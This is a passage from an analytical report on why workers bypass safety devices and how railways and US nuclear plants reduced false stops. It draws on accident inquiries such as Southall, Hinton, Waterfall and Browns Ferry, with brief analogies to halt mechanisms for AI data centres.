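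The isolation was one of several causes. The driver should have responded to the two caution signals whether or not he heard a horn. The train and the line also had equipment for Automatic Train Protection (ATP), a more advanced system that calculates a safe speed from the signals ahead and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. ATP could have stopped the train even if the driver had missed every signal, but nobody was using it that day.

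A working AWS would have sounded the horn at both caution signals. The first would probably have been enough to make a distracted driver look up, though a driver used to cancelling by reflex might have pressed the button twice and carried on. The case that isolating the AWS contributed to the deaths is therefore strong, but weaker than the case against the interlock bypass at the Institute pesticide plant, where an active interlock would have kept the feed valve closed regardless of what the operator was thinking.

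With the horn stuck on and the brakes applied, the driver had to isolate AWS to move the train, so the motive also differed from that of a crew tired of false alarms. The railway had provided the means of isolation for such situations. Isolating AWS became dangerous because the train then carried passengers at full speed with nothing to replace the missing warning.

### Untraced faults and the rule on delay

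Isolation was already a concern. In its report on the 1994 collision between two trains at Cowden in Kent, HSE had considered whether someone had isolated AWS and how staff reported isolations.

Uff reported that one train operator recorded 354 AWS faults and 83 isolations in service in less than nine months, or more than one fault a day and about two isolations a week. Maintenance staff recorded "no fault found" for 60% of an earlier set of 97 reported defects.

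Some of those reports may have been drivers' mistakes. Others probably concerned intermittent faults, which a technician could easily miss when testing a stationary train in a depot. The train would then return to service with the same equipment, as happened before Southall. A technician who finds nothing wrong after more than half of all reports may also search less thoroughly the next time. Uff's figures cannot show whether this cry-wolf effect occurred.

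The count of isolations is also a poor guide to how far trains ran without AWS, because that depends on how long each isolation lasted. Suppose the operator ran 40 trains a day, an invented figure that gives 10,800 train-days over nine months. If each of the 83 isolations lasted a full day, AWS was off for 0.8% of running, and the formula above puts the risk without AWS at only 1.3 times the risk with it. If each lasted an eighth of a day, AWS was off for about 0.1% of running, and the risk was about ten times as high. The 99% and the 83 may not cover the same trains, so this calculation shows only how much the result depends on the length of the isolations, which nobody seems to have recorded.

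The rule then in force encouraged long isolations. Staff had to withdraw a train with isolated AWS from service, but only where they could do so "without causing delay or cancellation". Staff can seldom replace an express in the middle of its working day without causing one or the other. The condition allowed any delay, however small, to outweigh the loss of protection, and a controller who left the train in service could say that he had followed the rule. The best practice that Marsh describes for process plants would instead have required a formal decision and a deadline.

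A 1978 rule had been worded more strictly, but strict wording has little effect unless somebody has a spare train or the authority to cancel a service. If managers cannot follow a rule on an ordinary weekday, staff may learn to ignore it.

### The Train Protection and Warning System

In October 1999, while the Southall inquiry was still under way, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, also in west London, and 31 people died in the collision. Uff and Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, then examined train protection together. The railway already planned to install the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which is simpler than ATP. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*, Uff and Cullen found weaknesses in TPWS but concluded that the current phase of the work, due to finish in 2003, should continue.

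TPWS applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal fitted with the equipment, or if sensors on the track before the signal show that the train is approaching too fast. A driver cannot prevent this braking by pressing the AWS button, so TPWS can still brake a train whose driver has cancelled the AWS warning by reflex. Drivers who obey the signals do not have to respond to TPWS, so it does not become a daily irritation that they get used to.

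TPWS does not solve the problem of isolation. On at least one locomotive, AWS and TPWS shared a control unit and the valve that the unit used to apply the brakes.

### Wootton Bassett

That locomotive was Tangmere, a steam engine from 1947 that had returned to the main line with modern safety equipment. On 7 March 2015 it was hauling 13 coaches from Bristol to Southend for the charter operator West Coast Railways. At about 17:25 it passed a red signal and stopped across Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire. A passenger train from Swansea to London had gone through the junction about 44 seconds earlier, and nobody was hurt.

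The driver had missed the previous signal, a yellow one about two kilometres before the red. RAIB found that activity in the cab had distracted him. He also misunderstood an AWS warning. The yellow signal had its own magnet, and another magnet, for a temporary speed restriction, lay just before it. Staff had put a sign for the restriction in the wrong place. The horn sounds the same for both magnets, so he may have taken the warning about the signal for one about the speed restriction.

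TPWS should then have slowed the train before it reached the red signal. It could not, because the crew had isolated AWS earlier in the journey to get round an automatic brake application at a speed restriction. The isolation blocked brake demands from both systems. The rules required the crew to stop and call the signaller, and prohibited them from isolating AWS in this way.

RAIB concluded that isolating AWS to get round a brake application had "almost certainly" become accepted practice among some crews on the locomotive, probably because drivers did not always notice the AWS warnings and were anxious to avoid the delay that followed a brake application. The horn and a flashing orange light were on the inside of the cab roof, above the driver and to one side. A driver who was watching the line properly could miss the horn, and the train would then brake to a halt.

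Wootton Bassett is a better example than Southall of unwanted stops leading a crew to disable a safety system. The equipment on Tangmere worked as designed, since the driver had not acknowledged the warning in time. But the crew learned nothing they needed to know about the track ahead from the stop, and by quickly isolating the equipment they avoided a stop, a call to the signaller and a late arrival. As on the Deepwater Horizon, the habit then spread among people who worked with the same equipment.

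RAIB treated the poor position of the warnings as an underlying factor, along with a weak safety culture at West Coast Railways. The company had either not adopted or not implemented measures to prevent the misuse of isolation. Moving the horn and light would give drivers fewer reasons to isolate AWS, and supervision could catch crews who already did so habitually.

The crew wanted to avoid one brake application from AWS, but they also lost TPWS, which had caused them no trouble. An AI data centre could have the same weakness if several protective functions act through one off-switch. An engineer who disabled the switch to stop false halts from one function would also lose the others.

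### Elstow

A false stop can also be dangerous when nobody bypasses anything. At about 17:13 on 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London hit the back of a stationary train from Nottingham near Elstow, south of Bedford. The driver of the Corby train died, and more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains were injured.

The Nottingham train had stopped unexpectedly because a fault in its AWS applied the brakes, as Railnews (2026) reported from RAIB's first statement. With the train on the track, the signal behind it changed to red. RAIB published an interim report on 1 October. According to Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*, video from the Corby train shows that the signal was correctly displaying red. The Corby train passed it at about 58 mph, still accelerating. Its driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at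 about 76 mph, and it hit the Nottingham train at about 50 mph.

*RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026) gives further details that need confirmation from a stronger source. On this account, the Nottingham train received an AWS warning at a green signal, where the driver should have heard the bell, and another train of the same new class later received a false warning at the same signal. The repeat could point to the track equipment, the trains or the way the two interact. A false horn alone does not stop a train. The brakes come on only if the driver does not acknowledge the horn in time or the system fails to register the acknowledgement, so investigators have to explain both the warning and the stop.

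Turner also reports that the Corby driver acknowledged an AWS warning and that his train then kept accelerating. This is consistent with reflex cancellation, but also with a misread signal, a medical problem or confusion about what the warning meant. *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes missed warnings and unrecognised alarms. These reports don't establish why the train passed the red signal, which RAIB is still investigating. RAIB is also examining the signalling and the site's risk assessments, according to UKNIP's *Investigation Launched Into Elstow Train Collision Killing Driver*. The rail regulator, ORR (2026), has a separate investigation under health and safety law, and Mondaq's *RAIB Interim Report Identifies Early Factors In Bedford Rail Crash* (2026) notes that the British Transport Police are looking into possible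 crimes.

Whatever the answer, the false stop left the Nottingham train standing in the path of the Corby train. The Nottingham train had been in no danger before it stopped, but its passengers then depended on the next driver to obey a red signal. In reliability terms, the AWS fault was a safe failure because it brought the train to rest.

A similar sequence seems to have preceded a much worse crash in Spain in October 2026. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) describes how a high-speed train hit another that had stopped near Urda because of a fault in the safety systems, killing at least 69 people. Investigators there have also not reached a conclusion about the causes.

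Most false stops on a railway cause only a delay. To use invented figures, if one driver in 20,000 passes the red signal behind a stopped train and one in 20 of those hits it, each false stop carries a 1 in 400,000 chance of a collision. A railway with 1,000 false stops a year would then have an average of one such collision every 400 years. A warning system that prevents crashes more often than that is still worth having. But the estimate assumes that the signals work and that other drivers are paying normal attention, and it would be far too low if the fault that stopped the first train had also affected the protection behind it.

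This risk gives railways a legitimate reason to let drivers isolate AWS. A train whose horn will not cancel cannot wait on a busy main line for a technician, and moving it may reduce the danger. But a driver whose real concern is the timetable can give the same reason for isolating the system, and a controller listening by radio may find it hard to tell the difference.

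## Dead-man pedals and vigilance devices on trains

AWS checks on the driver only when the train passes a magnet. If the driver collapses just after one, the train continues under power until the next. Many trains therefore also have a dead-man switch. Railways have several times changed what the driver must do to keep the train moving, partly because crews defeated the older devices and partly because an unconscious driver could keep them from triggering.

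### From a held pedal to a timer

The simplest device is a pedal or handle that the driver holds while the train is moving. If he lets go, the brakes come on, at once or after a short alarm. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990), a study for the US rail regulator, notes that a pedal restricts the driver's position. A healthy driver who moves his foot to ease a cramp can also cause a nuisance trip.

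In a later design, the driver has to release the pedal and press it again at intervals, or press a button when a timer runs down. A heavy object left on the pedal cannot do this, but the design gives the driver an extra task unrelated to driving.

In modern vigilance devices, which American railways call alerters, the timer also restarts whenever the driver moves the throttle, uses the brake or sounds the horn. If he does none of these for too long, a light flashes and then an alarm sounds. He can cancel the warning by pressing a button. The alerter that Rohter and Jacobius tested applied the brakes after 23 seconds of warnings and allowed less time between actions at higher speeds.

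| Device | What keeps the train moving | What can fool it | Burden on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held pedal or handle | Steady pressure | A slumped body or a heavy object | A fixed posture and constant effort |
| Pedal or button with a timer | A fresh press at intervals | A press made by reflex | An extra task all day |
| Timer reset by the controls | Any control movement or a button press | Activity without attention | Little when busy, more when idle |

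A control-reset timer gives more warnings when the driver has less to do. If the timer runs for a minute and the driver moves a control three times a minute on average, at random moments, he will get about nine warnings an hour, compared with 60 from a timer that only a button can reset. If he moves a control once every two minutes, he will get about 46. Warnings are therefore most frequent on long, quiet stretches, when he is also most likely to doze off.

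### The Hinton collision

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, entered a single-track section and hit a passenger train. The collision killed 23 people and injured 71. Neither train braked, although they were in view of each other for some seconds.

The leading locomotive of the freight train in the Hinton collision had a dead-man pedal. The *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found that crews routinely disabled these pedals and that doing so took almost no effort. Employees, unions, managers and the regulator had long known about the practice, and none of them had dealt with it properly.

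Drivers found the pedal tiresome to hold down, according to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*. The source is weak, a forum copy of an encyclopaedia article, but Foisy's description of the work makes the complaint easy to believe. After leaving Edson, the train would have climbed at full throttle and roughly 20 mph for about an hour and forty minutes. The cab was noisy, hot and poorly ventilated, and the crew had little to do except watch a familiar track. The driver had slept for at most three and a half hours during his break at Edson.

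Discomfort may not fully explain why crews disabled the pedal. An official who examined statements from crews working in the area that morning found 19 different possible rule violations. Foisy described a culture in which safety rules had become ritual and employees gained standing by not reporting one another, so crews had little reason to fear that anyone would object to a disabled pedal.

The collision destroyed the leading locomotive, so it is uncertain whether anyone had disabled its pedal that day. Foisy concluded only that a working pedal would have stopped the train if the driver's foot had come off it in time. He could not rule out a heart attack or stroke, because the driver had uncontrolled diabetes and a history of high blood pressure. If the driver had fallen asleep or died with his foot still on the pedal, the train could have kept running without any tampering.

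The second locomotive had a better device, the reset safety control. Its timer restarted when the driver touched one of six main controls or pressed a button, and crews found it much harder to disable. Under an agreement with the drivers' union, CN put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in the lead, but it had not given those locomotives priority when fitting the new device. As at Southall, staff could have put working protection at the front by rearranging the train.

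Foisy thought the reset safety control would have made the train far more likely to stop. That is convincing if the driver was asleep or incapacitated, because on a long run at steady throttle he would soon have had to press the button. If he was awake but not watching the signals, he could have pressed it and driven on.

### The Waterfall derailment

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train bound for Port Kembla left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power. The driver was almost certainly incapacitated. The train overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers.

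According to a summary held by Research Data Australia, the Special Commission of Inquiry led by Peter McInerney found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs kept the dead-man pedal set. The guard, the other safeguard against an incapacitated driver, did not stop the train either.

The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, because too much or too little pressure would apply the brakes. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall* reports the pedal forces measured on the crashed train and five others. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 to 10 kg, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. This margin probably prevented an emergency stop whenever a driver relaxed a leg, but it also meant that an unconscious driver could keep the brakes off with only about half the original force.

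The investigators then tested the pedal with three police volunteers of the same height and build as the driver, who had weighed about 118 kg. When the volunteers pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal in place. The investigators repeated some of the tests in the unused rear cab of a moving train and got similar results. The train also had a handle that the driver could hold twisted instead of using the pedal. An unconscious driver could keep the handle set too, but not reliably.

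An instructor had warned the railway 14 years earlier, in November 1988, soon after the trains entered service, that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer could not reproduce the problem at first, but in March 1991 it said this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Further letters, risk assessments and proposals for a vigilance device followed. Drivers also complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain. The investigators found only one change to the equipment. It altered the direction in which the handle twisted and was unrelated to the pedal's weakness.

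Routine tests could not have revealed the fault. Every 90 days, an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which showed that a deliberate push would set the pedal, but nobody measured how little force would keep it set. A stiffer pedal might have detected more incapacitated drivers, but it would have been more tiring for healthy ones, who already had reason to complain about the pedal.

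### Deliberate defeat and unaided failure

The Waterfall investigators also found signs that drivers had deliberately bypassed the pedal. Some drivers knew of colleagues who held it in place with an object from the cab, and marks under the desk in the train's rear cab matched this practice. All 29 other cars in a random sample had similar marks. If the sample was representative, at least about 90% of the fleet's cars probably had them.

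Defeating the pedal a few times can leave marks that last for years, so the marks do not show that drivers did it on 90% of journeys. The investigators also heard that maintenance staff might have made some of the marks. Witnesses also described ways of defeating the twist handle, which suggests that giving drivers a choice of two devices did not remove the motive to defeat them.

The pedal at Waterfall could fail without any tampering, because an unconscious driver's legs could keep it from releasing. Supervision and penalties might have deterred some drivers from bypassing the pedal, but they could not have corrected this flaw. An inspector who found no sign of tampering therefore could not safely assume that the pedal worked.

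Control-reset timers can also fail without anyone deliberately bypassing them. Many American locomotives have a horn sequencer, which sounds the required pattern at a road crossing after the driver operates a switch. The horn normally resets the alerter, because sounding it by hand shows that someone is at the controls. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) warns that an automated horn can interfere with this check. The sequencer then resets the timer without further action by the driver, much as a script could keep renewing an AI chip licence without anyone checking that its conditions still held.

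Railway workers still sometimes disable safety devices deliberately. On 26 May 2024, a track trolley ran downhill at about 20 mph towards people working on the line at North Rode in Cheshire. According to RailAdvent's *Report released after Cheshire railway incident* (2025), the trolley's operator had disabled the brake's failsafe function. Two staff members shouted a warning in time, and nobody was hurt.

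### Whether ordinary driving is a better check

For designers, these cases suggest that a device demanding constant effort gives a healthy person a reason to defeat it every hour he works. If ordinary work meets the device's requirements, he has much less to gain by defeating it. The evidence for the first point is stronger, although Hinton and Waterfall provide no comparison with similar crews who had a comfortable pedal. Rohter and Jacobius write in a description of their new alerter that nuisance "would inevitably lead" crews to circumvent or disable such systems, but they give no figures and were presenting their product as less of a nuisance.

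In their experiment, sixteen experienced drivers made two simulator runs with the new equipment and two without it, each lasting about an hour and a half. Their average score for handling the train was 79.8% with the equipment and 80.5% without it, so the alerter did not disrupt their work much or visibly improve it.

The test may have been too insensitive to show an improvement, because scores barely changed when drivers were tired. Rested drivers scored 80.2%, and those who had already worked or driven a simulator for at least four hours scored 80.1%. The tired drivers did let the timer run down to a warning more often, which suggests that the warnings reflected a real drop in alertness.

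None of the drivers let the warnings continue until the brakes came on. This is encouraging, but they drove with the alerter for only about 48 hours in total. Even if the alerter stopped a train by mistake once every 16 hours on average, or once every two eight-hour shifts, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no such stop in that time. Nobody seems to have published a rate of mistaken stops for trains in service, so it is hard to compare alerters with pedals as a source of nuisance trips.

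Reflex resets are equally hard to count. Drivers can come to press an alerter's reset button out of habit, as they can with the button that cancels an AWS warning. After two freight trains collided in Georgia in 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked the regulator to study better alerters. In 1997 the regulator told the NTSB that research had begun on a way to stop drivers from resetting alerters while dozing. The contractor then withdrew because it expected automatic systems for keeping trains apart to leave no market for the device.

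The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) later paid for pilot studies of whether drivers stop responding to sounds they hear too often. The researchers did not see this happen, but they tested only a few drivers in a simulator and recommended observing crews on real locomotives. A driver who knows researchers are watching him for an hour or two may stay more alert than one on his fourth night shift.

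A control-reset timer also takes time to detect a problem. At Waterfall, the driver probably last moved a control about 68 seconds before the train passed the last signal that investigators could use to time it. Only the more advanced vigilance devices could complete their warnings and brake within 60 seconds. A study for the Special Commission concluded that one already fitted to some intercity trains would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. But at 117 km/h a train covers almost two kilometres in a minute, and another train might reach a dangerous curve before the device braked. The NSW Ministry of Transport therefore did not regard vigilance devices as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man pedal, which acts as soon as the driver's foot comes off.

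Neither a dead-man pedal nor a vigilance device protects against a driver who is awake but mistaken. On 21 November 2023, a CN locomotive hit a stationary commuter train at a station in Montreal. Transport Action's *CN collision with Exo train attributed to lack of Enhanced Train Control* (2025) reports that the crew had passed a signal requiring them to limit their speed and be ready to stop. They believed the track was clear and accelerated. Opening the throttle is the kind of action that a vigilance device registers as a sign of alertness. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada then called for automatic train control, according to Progressive Railroading's *Safety board calls on Transport Canada to adopt automatic train control technology* (2025). Foisy had urged the rapid introduction of such technology 39 years earlier.

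Another option is to monitor the driver directly. In research for the Federal Railroad Administration's *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested driver-monitoring systems in a locomotive simulator between 2022 and 2024. Similar systems in cars typically use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. They require no action from a driver who is paying attention, and he cannot satisfy them just by pressing a button. But the researchers found that the technology needed further refinement for locomotives, where a driver may need to look away from the track to read an instrument or a written order. If the system treated each of those glances as inattention, drivers would soon have a reason to bypass it by covering the camera.

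## How nuclear plants cut unplanned shutdowns without weakening protection

American nuclear plants kept their automatic shutdowns and worked on whatever was setting them off, whereas railways often changed the device that caused unwanted stops. A scram, or reactor trip, sends control rods into the core and stops the nuclear chain reaction within seconds. US reactors averaged eight scrams each in 1980, according to Lochbaum (2018) in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Owners had a strong motive to prevent them, since Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, estimate that a reactor loses about two days of generation each time. By the early 2020s, the average had fallen to about one scram every two years.

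### The fall in scrams since 1980

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, measures unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, the hours when a reactor sustains a chain reaction. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains that 7,000 hours is one year of operation at about 80% availability. An hourly rate allows a fairer comparison over time than a yearly one, because reactors used to stand idle much more often. Their capability factor, the share of possible output they were able to produce, rose from 62.7% in 1980 to 93.4% in 2018, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020).

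The institute, the industry's trade association, also gives the combined number of unplanned manual and automatic scrams for each year from 1988. That number fell from 285 in 1988 to 48 in 2019. The figure for 2000, 92 scrams, matches the count in the regulator's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (NRC, 2002).

*Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Schuler and Burkhart, 1996) reports the industry's claim that automatic scrams fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. It also gives a capability factor of 82.6% for 1995, which allows a rough check. The rates below assume that each reactor was critical for a share of the year equal to the capability factor, and that 109, 104 and 98 reactors were operating in 1995, 2000 and 2018.

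| Year | Unplanned scrams | Per reactor | Capability factor | Estimated rate per 7,000 critical hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | – | 8 | 62.7% | 10 |
| 1995 | 157 | 1.4 | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 92 | 0.9 | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| 2018 | 44 | 0.4 | 93.4% | 0.4 |

On these figures the rate fell by 86% between 1980 and 1995, so the industry's claim looks about right. The regulator's data can confirm only part of the fall, because the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* goes back only to 1985. There were more than 500 scrams that year, which implies a fall of about 70% over the next ten years. The fact sheet gives about 50 scrams for 2007 and the institute gives 70, apparently because the NRC's chart leaves out manual scrams.

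Progress later slowed, with 65 scrams in 2005 and 64 in 2015. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, from the trade site NukeWorker, lists 779 scrams since 2011, including 19 so far in 2026. If its figures for 2011 to 2019 match the institute's, there were about 44 scrams a year from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 0.4 per 7,000 critical hours.

### What the plants changed

Engineers began by finding out what caused the scrams. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 conference paper, found that the most frequent causes were faults in the turbine-generators and in the feedwater and condensate systems, which return water to be boiled again. Electrical faults and the reactor protection system itself were also significant causes. Plants of similar design and age had very different scram rates. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear companies had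 founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, therefore visited plants with few scrams and compiled over 100 improvements to equipment, testing, maintenance and training.

Lochbaum offers a less flattering explanation for the decline. New machines have many early faults, and scrams became rarer as plants found and fixed them. This probably accounts for some of the fall, but it does not explain why plants of the same age had such different scram rates, which suggests that how people ran them also mattered.

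One change was to look beyond the immediate cause of each scram. In 2009, a test at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa interrupted a control loop because a revision to the test procedure had introduced an error. The plant's investigators also found that changes to wiring steps in test procedures did not get the same review as changes to maintenance work, so the same mistake could have happened in other tests.

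Plants also reduced scrams by removing single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure alone can shut down the plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute cites INPO's work on these as one reason scrams fell. In feedwater control, for example, if an electronic controller fails and a valve closes, the water level drops until the protection system scrams the reactor. Quinn and colleagues recommend adding a second controller for each valve, as some plants had already done, and replacing air-driven valve positioners with electric ones that have backup power.

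Quinn and colleagues found 383 scrams between January 2007 and July 2012 and analysed the 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. Feedwater control accounted for the most, with 26. The reactor protection system was second with 16, 15 of them during testing or maintenance.

The protection system scrams the reactor only if at least two of its three or four channels signal a trip. During a test, technicians often have to put one channel in the tripped state. With four channels, a signal from any one of the other three is then enough to scram the reactor. At Braidwood in Illinois in 2009, a momentary spike in one channel did this while another was under test. Investigators found no mistake or broken part that explained the spike, and named the design as the root cause. At the same site the next year, a logic card failed unnoticed and put the system halfway to a trip, and a routine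 test then completed the trip.

Many plants now allow technicians to bypass the channel under test for a limited time. Two of the other three channels must then agree, so one stray signal cannot cause a trip and one hidden failure cannot prevent it. In a three-channel system, the bypass leaves two channels that must both agree. A hidden failure in either would then prevent a trip, so the time limit is more important. Quinn and colleagues also suggest testing less often, where a risk analysis supports it, and installing an indicator that shows when the system is already halfway to a trip. Less frequent tests give technicians fewer chances to cause a scram but leave hidden faults in place for longer.

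Engineers can also review the set-point, the reading at which a trip occurs. Quinn and colleagues propose adjusting one set-point for a sudden loss of electrical load on Westinghouse reactors as the fuel ages, because the fuel's age affects how the reactor responds to temperature changes. A plant would first have to analyse the effects on safety and get the NRC's approval, unlike a caretaker who turns down a gas detector because it keeps going off.

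### Reducing power instead of stopping

Many faults do not require a complete shutdown. If one of two feedwater pumps fails, the other may supply enough water for the reactor to run at lower power. An automatic system can reduce power in time, a step called a runback. Pressurised-water reactors do this by reducing the turbine's load, and boiling-water reactors by slowing the pumps that circulate water through the core. Some reactors designed by Combustion Engineering can insert only some of their control rods, in effect a partial trip, when the generator suddenly loses its load. The plant must also be able to release the surplus steam.

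A runback has to act before the reactor reaches a limit that requires a full scram. At Brunswick in North Carolina in 2010, the runback came too late because small dampeners fitted in 1977 had delayed the signal that starts it, and the water level fell below the scram limit.

Operators can also respond too slowly. At Arkansas Nuclear One in December 2009, operators shut down an overheating feedwater pump and began reducing power. Their procedure limited how fast they could reduce power, and the other pump supplied less water than engineers had originally estimated. They scrammed the reactor by hand when the water level had dropped to about 27%. The simulator they had trained on used the same estimates, so it recovered more easily than the plant did.

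Quinn and colleagues proposed more of this automation in 2012, after most of the fall in scrams had happened. Partial power reduction may explain some of the improvement at plants that had it, but their report does not measure how much.

### False trips and real disturbances

Most of the avoided scrams were probably correct responses to real plant conditions rather than nuisance trips. When a feedwater valve closes by mistake, the water level falls and the reactor needs to stop, even if the original fault was trivial. Just over half of the 96 scrams in the sample came from feedwater valves, pumps and their controls.

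The protection system's 16 scrams are closer to the usual idea of a false trip, but they are also a mixture, since Quinn and colleagues include the Brunswick scram, where the water level really had fallen. Almost any false trip during testing would have met their criteria for the sample, so the protection system probably caused only a small share of all 383 scrams, about 4% if these 16 were the only ones.

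Other data suggest that plants became steadier. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows that automatic scrams per reactor fell from 0.64 in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008. Unplanned power changes, which can happen without a scram, fell from 1.51 to 0.89 per 7,000 critical hours. Making the trips less sensitive would not by itself explain the drop in power changes.

The nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence that operators can make a machine more stable than that they can make its safety system better at telling when a trip is needed. An AI data centre could likewise reduce halts caused by real power or cooling faults by making those systems more reliable, but that would not prevent a halt caused by an expired chip licence or a mistaken order.

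### Why operators could not simply bypass the trips

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the protection channels that must work and limit how long each may be out of service. Staff often have to put a faulty channel in the tripped state. This makes a false scram more likely until they repair the channel, so the plant has a reason to repair it quickly. At Southall, by contrast, the railway could leave a train's warning system isolated and keep to its timetable.

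Plants also have to report scrams to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, its staff review the immediate notifications and later reports to identify scrams and learn from them. Since Three Mile Island, at least two NRC inspectors have been based at every plant. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), the industry itself accepts that every unplanned scram leads to at least a follow-up inspection.

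The NRC also grades reactors on how often they scram. According to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), it set the first threshold so that about 95% of plants would stay within it. Exceeding the threshold can lead to extra inspections. Salem 2 in New Jersey exceeded it in 2016 with a fourth unplanned scram, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. In the public overall results for 2024, 85 of 94 reactors were in the highest performance category, and the 2025 results were better, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

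These controls make it hard to secretly disable a reactor trip. But nobody seems to have published a count of unauthorised bypasses at US reactors, so we can only infer from the controls that they are rare. The controls also failed to prevent the best-known case of a plant running without a working automatic scram.

### Failures to scram at Browns Ferry and Salem

An anticipated transient without scram is a fairly ordinary disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety advisers, pointed out that a common cause could disable the whole protection system. Lochbaum describes the decade of argument that followed. In 1973 the regulator set a target of at most one serious accident of this kind per ten million reactor-years, and in 1978 it relaxed the target to one per million. Some experts put the risk from existing designs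 as high as one in a thousand, while others thought it was already below the target, and they had too little data to settle the question.

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama pressed the scram buttons on a reactor running at about a third of full power. Of its 185 control rods, 76 did not go fully in. A second attempt left 59 rods partly out, and a third left 47. The fourth, nearly 15 minutes after the first, inserted them all. The likely cause was a blockage in the pipework that drained water from the rods' hydraulic pistons. Half the rods shared that pipework, so one blockage could affect all of that half.

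On 22 February 1983, two circuit breakers at Salem 1 failed to open and cut the power to the magnets holding up the control rods. Opening either one would have shut down the reactor. Operators shut it down by hand, did not realise that the automatic shutdown had failed, and later restarted the reactor. Three days later both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand after 25 seconds. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poor maintenance of the parts that should have opened the breakers. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

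The failed part was designed to open the breaker when it lost its electrical signal, following the de-energise principle, but its latch had jammed. The breakers also had a second opening mechanism, the shunt trip, which works when it receives current. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) required plants to make the automatic scram signal operate the shunt trip too. Together, the two mechanisms protect against a lost signal and against a jam in one of them.

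Extra equipment did not address everything that had gone wrong. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how a second scram system would solve a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. The NRC also asked plants to manage their equipment better. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) recommended requiring better shutdown systems or better means of limiting the harm if they failed, and in 1984 the NRC adopted a rule on transients without scram.

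Lochbaum thinks the rule came too late to matter, because the NRC's orders after Browns Ferry and Salem had already dealt with the problem. He notes that the NRC later judged the rule effective. Either way, plants were strengthening their shutdown systems in the same years that they were reducing scrams. The failures at Browns Ferry and Salem happened before most of that reduction, so it cannot have caused them.

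### Measured reliability

The best evidence on whether protection weakened comes from *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), which examined the reliability of Westinghouse protection systems from 1984 to 1995. US reactors scrammed only a few thousand times in those years, too few to observe a very rare failure directly. The researchers therefore reviewed about 15,000 event reports, calculated how often individual components failed, and combined the results in a model of the whole system.

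Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives a main estimate of 0.000022 failures per demand for one common design, or about one in 45,000, with an uncertainty range from about one in 170,000 to one in 18,000. Common-cause failures account for about 95% of the total, and the breakers that failed at Salem were no longer the main contributor. Several components failed less often over the period, and none failed more often.

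Over roughly the same years, annual scrams fell by about 70%. This is good evidence that plants did not reduce scrams by letting their protection systems decay, but it covers only Westinghouse designs and stops in 1995. For later years, the NRC's trend figures show safety-system failures of all kinds falling from 1.68 per reactor in 1999 to 0.64 in 2008. This also suggests that protection did not decay, though the figures do not separate out the scram system.

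Using the NRC's models and data, the Nuclear Energy Institute estimates that the risk of core damage at six types of plant fell by a factor of 4.3 on average after the early 1990s. Part of this result is circular, because the models count scrams among the events that can start an accident, so fewer scrams automatically lower the calculated risk. The institute also found that safety equipment spent slightly more time out of service for testing and maintenance, partly because the NRC had allowed longer outages. In its calculations, better reliability more than made up for the lost time.

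Fewer real disturbances reduce the danger even if the protection system is no more reliable. When operators can scram the reactor by hand, the estimated chance that it fails to scram when needed is 0.0000055. A reactor that needed to scram eight times a year would therefore fail to do so about once in 23,000 years, compared with about once in 360,000 years if it needed to scram once every two years. Removing false trips doesn't reduce this risk, because they occur when no scram is needed.

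### Whether counting scrams discourages manual ones

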